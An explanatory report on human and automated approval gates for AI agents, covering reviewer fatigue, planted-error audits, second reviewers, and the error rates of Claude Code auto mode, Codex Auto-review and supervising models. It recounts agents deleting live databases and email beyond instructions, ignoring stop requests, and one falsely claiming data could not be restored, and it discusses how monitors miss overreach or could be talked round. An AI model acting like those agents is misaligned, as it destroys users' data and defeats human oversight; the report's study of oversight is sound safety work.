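Mitchell and colleagues collected many other ways to support reviewers, but did not test them. The table lists the main ones and the better screens, with the closest evidence for each.

| Remedy | Tested on approval of agents' actions? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More informative approval screens | Yes | Hossain and colleagues' experiment |
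| Checklists of requirements and assumptions | No, only on finished answers | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the agent's | No, a proposal | Research on other AI advice |
| Planted errors | No, a proposal | Airport screening, radiology and laboratory searches |
| A second reviewer | No, a proposal | Mammography and laboratory searches |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | No, a proposal | Mixed results from other jobs |
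| Regular practice without the agent | No, a proposal | Research on loss of skill |
| Rewards for careful review instead of volume | No, a proposal | Argument from workplace incentives |

Recording a judgement first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer already seen. The support lead would read the client's message and the refund policy, write down what she would offer, and only then see the agent's draft. This might also help with a problem Tang and colleagues observed, where people overseeing an agent looked only at the product it had selected.

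The drawback is that the reviewer redoes part of the agent's job, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A quicker version would suit the deletion. The owner of the customer table enters roughly how many test accounts she expects before the screen shows the count. If she enters 40, a count of 312 should make her suspicious even if she can't read SQL.

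### Planted errors

A company can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by slipping known bad proposals into their queue. The software has to mark these internally and block them even if the reviewer approves them. Because the company already knows the right verdict, it doesn't have to rely on reviewers' own decisions to measure their accuracy.

Airports have long done something similar. Software projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a real bag, then gives feedback to the security officer who inspects it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how many airports, following EU rules, retrain officers who detect too few of these images and require them to pass a test before they return to screening.

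In a study at a European airport, officers detected 88% of the planted threats. They would probably detect a smaller share of real threats. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic, a figure corrected for the extra missed images in the sample. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

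An absurd planted email, such as one promising £24,000 for a broken lamp, would be just as misleading. The company should copy mistakes its agent has made, like a refund for damage that the client reported too late. Realistic tests are possible. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added known cancer cases to the normal work of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising an added case. As a group, they missed a larger share of cancers in this setting than six of them did in a test where cancers were common.

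Measuring a reviewer's catch rate with planted errors takes a long time. If a reviewer stops 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, it still runs from about 50% to 70%, and planting 100 errors at one per working day would take about five months. A company will usually get a useful estimate for a team sooner than for one person.

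Planted errors may also improve detection, although the evidence is weaker. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a crowded screen. In one experiment, 32 students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets when the researchers planted extra targets and gave feedback on them, and 68.0% when they didn't. False alarms did not rise significantly. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, and planting only one of them did not improve detection of the other. If this applies to approvals, planting wrong refund amounts won't help reviewers notice a faulty `DELETE` pattern.

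Other results are less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) replaced a second screener with planted targets, keeping the workload the same, and found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. In their more realistic experiment, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that feedback did not help people spot rare fake identity documents. The main reason to plant errors at an approval gate is therefore to measure how well reviewers catch them.

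### A second reviewer

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two reviewers' errors are. Suppose each misses 40% of bad proposals and either can stop an action. Together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their errors are independent, and 40% if they always miss the same proposals.

Two reviewers' errors can overlap even if they never talk to each other, because some proposals are harder than others. If each reviewer misses 10% of the easy half and 70% of the hard half, each misses 40% overall. Both reviewers miss the same proposal in 1% of the easy half and 49% of the hard half, which averages 25%, compared with 16% if all proposals were equally hard.

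Experimental results differ on this question. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people in a Berlin laboratory searched blurred images for a rare letter. Those working alone found 39.8% of the targets, so two such people with independent errors would find about 64%. Pairs found 70.9%, partly because each member did slightly better than people working alone. The pair members' errors were close to independent, but they worked separately and could not see each other's results.

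Chen and Howe cite earlier search experiments in which two people tended to miss the same targets. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that a second reader raised the number of cancers detected from 137 to 148 in a breast screening programme covering 28,636 women. The share missed fell from 12.2% to 5.2%, but it would have fallen to about 1.5% if the two readers' errors had been independent. The readers settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration, which may also have discarded some correct suspicions.

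Whether the second person sees the first person's decision also matters. In Cymek's other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that apparently came from a reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. Their detection rate was not significantly lower, but the quicker search suggests that they partly relied on the marks.

An approval gate probably works better when the second reviewer can't see the first reviewer's verdict and the two know different things. A database administrator and the owner of the customer table are less likely to make the same mistake than two database administrators. A company can check this by planting errors and counting how often both reviewers miss the same one.

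### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. These measures seem sensible, but research on other jobs doesn't show clearly how to schedule them. The radiologists in Mou and colleagues' example raised more false alarms as the morning went on, but the mammogram readers in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* mostly improved as they worked. One possible reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen as long as the reader wants, whereas a signal on a radar display may disappear.

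An approval request also waits for the reviewer, so fatigue may harm reviewers less than it harms radar operators, but a growing queue could push them to hurry. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* notes that findings on how long people should work without a break often appear contradictory. A company would do better to compare the share of planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in a shift than to copy another profession's break schedule.

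Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for a fall in review time while the approval rate stays the same. This is easier than planting errors, but it can mislead because reviewers may also speed up as they learn or get a better screen. Cymek's participants cut their search time from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds per image over about an hour without finding significantly fewer targets. Timing reviews also puts reviewers under surveillance, and they can meet any minimum time the company sets by leaving the request open.

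### Screens for the email and the deletion

The table applies these findings to the two running examples. Some details, such as the earlier £60 payment and the nine customers with paid orders, are invented.

| On the screen | Refund email | Deletion | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The recipient, the full text and the £240 | The full command and the database it would change | Exact arguments accompanied a fall in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 43.3% |
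| Original request | The client's message and the relevant refund policy | "Clear the test accounts out of the customer table" | Adding the instruction and history accompanied a fall from 43.3% to 32.5% |
| Consequence, calculated from records | "The company would pay this client £240, in addition to £60 refunded on Monday" | "This would permanently delete 312 records, including nine customers with paid orders" | The ledger accompanied a further fall to 24.2%, though this step is uncertain |
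| Steps that led here | The order, the delivery date and the earlier refund, each with a link | How the agent chose the pattern, and all 312 rows | A one-sentence consequence did not help with violations that ran through several steps |
| Assumptions | The client wants money instead of a replacement | Every address containing "test" is a test account | Only two of 12 people noticed the agent's assumption about residence |
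| Missing information | The system has no record of phone calls | Nobody has confirmed that the backup works | Incomplete records reduced the ledger software's detection of violations |

The screen should put the nine customers with paid orders at the top of the 312 rows, so the reviewer sees them without having to think of checking for paid orders. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with silent defects, the most common reason people failed was that they didn't choose the right thing to examine.

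Neither screen should show a green tick or the agent's assurance that the action is safe, given the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed. Only the support lead needs to review the email. If nobody can restore the deleted records, the database administrator should also decide on the deletion, without seeing the table owner's verdict.

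## What records of use and incidents show

Records of real use cover far more decisions than the experiments do, and the people deciding have their own files and money at stake. But these records rarely show whether each approved action was acceptable.

### What a 93% approval rate can mean

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A sceptic could take this as proof that people approve without reading, and an optimist could take it as proof that the agent rarely proposes anything bad. The number alone supports neither conclusion, because it depends on the base rate p, the catch rate r and the false rejection rate f all at once:

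approval rate = p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)

Very different reviewers can produce the same 93%:

| Reviewer | Base rate, p | Catch rate, r | False rejection rate, f | Harmful actions approved per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Misses half of the bad proposals | 1% | 50% | 6.6% | 5 |
| Matches Yan's participants who decided on every action | 2% | 59.7% | 5.9% | 8 |
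| Refuses 7% of proposals at random | 7% | 7% | 7% | 65 |

Knowing what share of proposals are bad would not help much in estimating how often users catch them. If 1% of proposals are bad and users refuse 7% of all proposals, they must be refusing between 6.1% and 7.1% of the good ones, but they could be refusing anywhere from none to all of the bad ones. Bad proposals would be so rare that catching or missing them would barely change the approval rate. Users may also refuse a harmless command because they would rather do the job another way.

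### Approval fatigue in deployed tools

Anthropic gives the 93% figure while discussing approval fatigue, and writes that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. That is plausible, but direct evidence from users is limited. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 agent users before testing a new permission system on them. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away. The participants were volunteers from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the proportions may not hold for other users.

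*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. An approval log doesn't show which of these reasons led someone to approve an action.

"Always Allow" also affects what the log contains, because it turns a decision about one command into a standing rule and the software stops prompting users about similar commands. The most impatient users may therefore contribute few of the decisions behind a figure like 93%.

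Companies have responded mainly by asking for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts when it runs commands automatically inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that only about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user. Neither figure measures whether people judge the remaining requests better. In Yan's experiment, filtering out most of the routine requests did not make participants noticeably more selective.

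### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Many people eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

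Some of this difference may arise because people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those who found the agent useful. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

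Interrupting an agent works well when a programmer can undo what it has done, but it is a poor substitute for approval when the harm takes only seconds and is irreversible. Such actions seem uncommon. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

If that share held for a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, requiring approval for every irreversible action would produce 80 requests a day. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to handle them, compared with almost 17 hours under the 5% routing rule discussed earlier. But nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where most changes are easy to undo. A much larger share of calls would be irreversible for a support agent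 that writes to clients all day.

About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), partly because approving each step is less practical when a task has more steps. Claude, Anthropic's model, estimated all these figures by judging each call in isolation. Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether somebody at the customer's company checked the result later.

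### Reviewers who approve more over time

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which another person reviews before it becomes part of the project. These reviews are a form of human approval that leaves a public record. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used that record to examine whether people become more lenient as they review more work by coding agents. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents.

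Yu and colleagues put the reviews in order of the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten equal groups:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates are far below 93% partly because reviewers on GitHub can comment without giving a verdict. Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

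Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approval rates, meaning that reviewers looked less closely after many good experiences. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code had improved. The study's four main agents all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

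Their other checks also don't settle whether reviewers became more lenient toward agents or the agents improved. Approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, but better agents would produce the same contrast between people's and agents' pull requests. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed flat, but a change can become more correct without becoming shorter. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, which we would also expect if all three had improved.

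The best argument for habituation is that approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date. If the agent's improvement explained the pattern, approval should have followed the date more closely. Yu and colleagues tested this with a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers. However, a person's review count rises over time, and some had done as few as 10 reviews, so the models could not reliably separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would have improved the proposals they received even if the agent hadn't improved.

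The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes time in the queue, so the increase doesn't mean that reviewers spent longer reading the code.

### Twice the output and thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized software company, comes closer to measuring the results of less careful review. It followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

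The company roughly reached its goal. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
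| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Those approvals leave no evidence that the reviewer read the change. They aren't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong.

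The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though one might expect it to have risen if human comments had been stopping many serious defects. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after completing a change written by AI.

This is some reassurance for companies that worry about approval fatigue, but it has several possible explanations. The agents may have written better code, the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews may never have caught much. Defects may also have gone unnoticed, because a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and people who read less code notice fewer problems. He and colleagues therefore conclude only that the data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

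They also found no sign that reviewers were especially lenient towards AI's work. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion, than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Yu and colleagues observed a decline in comments, but they compared the same reviewers over time rather than two kinds of change in the same month. Both findings could be true if reviewers commented less on everything.

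The company could accept less thorough review more easily than most users of an approval gate, because a programmer can reverse a bad code change.

### 290 reports of damage to files

Reports of harm allow researchers to work backwards from the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused demonstrated harm. The research team assigned causes to each report:

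| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **User's review of the agent's actions** | **105** |
| User had approved all actions automatically | 80 |
| Approval prompt did not show the effect | 31 |
| **Model did not follow an instruction** | **56** |
| Model ignored the instruction | 38 |
| Instruction had dropped out of the model's context | 28 |

A report can involve several causes. The counts for the two kinds of review failure add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both.

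Automatic approval appears more than twice as often as an uninformative prompt, so in many of these cases no one reviewed the harmful action. One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The classification has no separate category for clear prompts that people approved without thinking, so it can't show how common those were.

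Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports. That is within the range of its use in Claude Code sessions, from about 20% for newer users to over 40% for experienced ones, so the reports do not show that automatic approval is riskier than asking for approval. A proper comparison would need the number of actions that ran under each setting, and the reports also cover many products other than Claude Code.

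The reports are more useful for estimating the loss L in the cost rule. In 40% of the cases of harm or attack with a known outcome, full recovery was impossible, and in another 29%, recovery took substantial effort. People presumably report bad losses more often than trivial ones, so these shares are probably too high for mistakes in general.

### A deletion with no gate

Individual incidents can show which part of a safeguard failed. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

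The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and working on a routine task in a test environment. It had a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one request, which deleted the database and the backups stored with it within nine seconds.

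Railway's API carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it, although a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms this difference. The company later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to API requests.

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the blame. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but admits that the website did not make that option obvious.

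Requiring approval in Cursor might also have stopped the request. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, argues that Cursor requires approval for outside tools unless the user has exempted them, and that teams like PocketOS switch such protections off. Crane mentions written safety rules, including one against destructive commands the user had not requested, but no approval prompt for the deletion.

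A reviewer might not have recognised the danger from the request, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. The 48-hour delay would have protected the data even if nobody had understood the request. In the cost rule, the delay raises u, the probability that somebody can undo the deletion, and so reduces the loss without relying on a reviewer's catch rate.

### A gate that existed only as an instruction

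In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to her inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to," according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent deleted her email without confirming first.

The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, shortening earlier text to make room for more. Compaction removed the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages.

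The agent carried on even though Yue sent it several messages over about three minutes telling it to stop. She had no enforced gate and no enforced stop control on her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she later called it a "rookie mistake". The 28 file reports in which an instruction had dropped out of the model's context describe the same kind of failure.

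An incident in July 2025 also involved an instruction that nothing enforced. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation protects the live data even if the model fails to follow an instruction.

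After the deletions, the Replit and PocketOS agents both wrote apologetic explanations listing the rules they had broken. These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the deletions, since a model can write a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The false claim about Lemkin's data is a reason to check such statements against the software's logs.

### A check that a person handed to the agent

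Of these cases, the one closest to a wrongly given approval happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published under the name alexeyondata, he describes how the agent Claude Code wiped out the platform's live systems while he was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure.

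Terraform's `plan` command lists the changes it would make, so that someone can review them before the `apply` command carries them out. In a discussion that dsr12 (2026) started about the post, a commenter quotes Grigorev's admission that he let the agent run both commands "instead of going through the plan manually". The commenter objects that the two steps exist so that someone can confirm the plan before applying it.

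Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to tell the live systems from duplicates that were safe to delete. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Grigorev knew Terraform well enough to teach it, but his expertise did not help because he did not apply it to the list of changes. He eventually restored the database.

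None of these four cases involves a wrong email to a client, but such emails may be common and go unreported. A company that promises someone the wrong refund has little reason to publicize it, and one mistaken email attracts less attention than a missing database.

### The actions that reviewers stopped

Incident reports also leave out nearly every bad action that reviewers stop. If the owner of a customer table refuses a bad `DELETE`, no records are lost and usually nobody files a report. The same ten published reports of disasters could come from reviewers who caught 10 of 20 bad actions (50%) or 9,990 of 10,000 (99.9%).

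Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude Code went beyond what an employee wanted. This small set includes some successes for human approval, since employees refused some of the actions. Somebody flagged the others afterwards. In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent tried to delete every branch on a shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A `DELETE` command with the pattern `'%test%'` could also remove more than the user intended.

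Anthropic does not report how many of the 52 actions the employees themselves refused. A catch rate calculated from that number would still be too high, because the collection leaves out any harmful action that an employee approved and nobody later flagged.

A company can learn more from its own records if it audits approved actions as well as refused ones. In the earlier table, one reviewer faces a base rate of 1% and misses half of the harmful proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, this reviewer refuses about 70 and approves about 930, with five harmful ones in each group. An auditor could check all 70 refusals in an afternoon. But a random sample of 200 approvals would contain only about one harmful action, and the auditor would need to check around 1,900 approvals, from about 2,000 proposals, to expect ten harmful ones.

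## How automated reviewers compare with people

Unlike a person, a model reviewer doesn't get tired. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many users who used to answer every approval request now see very few.

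### How auto mode decides

Each proposed action goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, along with actions the user has already permitted. Auto mode ignores permissions so broad that they would let the agent run any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can review and reverse them.
3. A fast model filter checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
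4. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do. If no user is available, it ends the session.

The model reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the results because they may contain hidden instructions. The reviewer also did worse on overreach when it saw the explanations and results. But without the results, it can't check facts that appear only there. For the `DELETE` command, it would see the pattern and the request to clear out test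 accounts, but not the list of customers who match the pattern.

### The first published error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, the 52 real cases of overreach described in the previous section, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| | Real actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach wrongly allowed | Simulated leaks wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
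| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cuts needless blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also approves some overreach that the filter had flagged.

A miss rate of 17% is about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval reflects only chance variation and does not account for overreach that nobody noticed, which is missing from this collection.

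### Mistaking a related request for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the reviewer may treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. It may also treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

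This error is more likely when the request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the model reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of auto mode. The tasks deliberately leave some limits unstated. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the answer key permits deleting only the user's own.

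Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the agent broke a rule that didn't appear in the request or in any tool's results. A human reviewer from outside the project couldn't have known the rule either, though the user might have.

Yang and colleagues then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

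| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved: limits unstated | Limits stated | Authorised actions refused: limits unstated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the tasks were rerun from the beginning with the limits stated in the request, no agent proposed an unauthorised action in 384 attempts. A company might therefore gain more from a clearer request, such as "delete only the accounts on this list", than from a better reviewer. However, the wording of the limits came from the answer key, and a busy employee would sometimes forget to include one.

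Stating the limits didn't remove every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 unauthorised actions as medium-risk and poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem of unstated limits. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict at the reasoning step, which Claude Code treats as a block. On 224 authorised actions from other tasks, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134. A high catch rate is therefore little evidence of a good reviewer unless the false rejection rate is also known.

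### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to do something outside it. In Auto-review, a second agent answers these requests. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, it can see tool results. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions:

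- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask the user.

Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Codex stops its current work after three refusals in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI lets the user approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer can refuse it again.

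In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Counting its refusals as errors assumes that the users were right, but some of the refused requests may have been bad actions that the users had let through. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

### Models that step in during a task

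An agent may still do the wrong thing after a bad action is blocked. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a supervising model could correct a failing agent. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, on tasks such as paying compensation for late deliveries. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the work so far and the action about to run. It could replace one such action per task with its own, and it didn't know how the task would end. Of the 87 recorded runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

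To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment it occurred, replaced the agent's action and let the same agent finish the task. They ran this five times with the replacement and five times with the original action, then subtracted the original's success rate from the replacement's. The supervisor therefore received no credit for a recovery the agent would have made anyway. To get the net score, they also deducted five points for every intervention.

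| Supervising model | Intervened in failing runs | Gain in success rate on failing runs | Intervened in successful runs | Net score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
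| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

The supervisors stepped in during almost every failing run but rescued fewer than half of them. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened early and made the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The same model did much better when it examined the runs afterwards, knowing that they had failed, and its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points. The three other models tested both ways showed no clear difference, but GPT-6.1 Sol's results suggest that a model that explains past failures well may not prevent new ones.

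Needless interventions did no measurable damage in this simulation because the agents still finished their work. How heavily to penalize them depends on how much an interruption matters. Raising the penalty for each one from five points to 20 lowers Gemini's net score from 29.1 to 18.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 18.1 to 6.9.

Whether a reviewer is worth using also depends on how often agents fail. In this test, 71% of the runs were failing. If only 20 in 1,000 were failing, GPT-6 Luna would interrupt about 314 good runs at the rate observed here, and at five points each, those interruptions would lose more points than its repairs gained. Claude Haiku 5.5 would interrupt about 39 and still be worth using. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 25 successful runs.

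### Giving people and a model the same commands

Yan's participants approved 40.3% of overreaching actions when they decided on every action, and auto mode approved 17% of Anthropic's 52 cases. These figures don't show that the model is the better reviewer, because the tests differed. Anthropic's cases came from coding sessions, whereas Yan's included a phone call that many people would welcome. Yan's participants read plain descriptions, while the model read commands and the user's messages. Frequent overreach may also have kept Yan's participants alert, whereas repeated approvals shouldn't affect a model that judges each action separately.

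Auto mode's miss rate ranges from 5.7% on simulated data leaks to 54% on Yang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. On attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the reviewer.

A fair test would give human reviewers and the model the same proposals and the same information. The testers would decide the correct verdicts beforehand and use mostly acceptable proposals, so that the test also measured false rejections.

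In August, Anthropic published a study that does part of this. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
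|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's stayed the same. The testers' decline is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue with coding agents.

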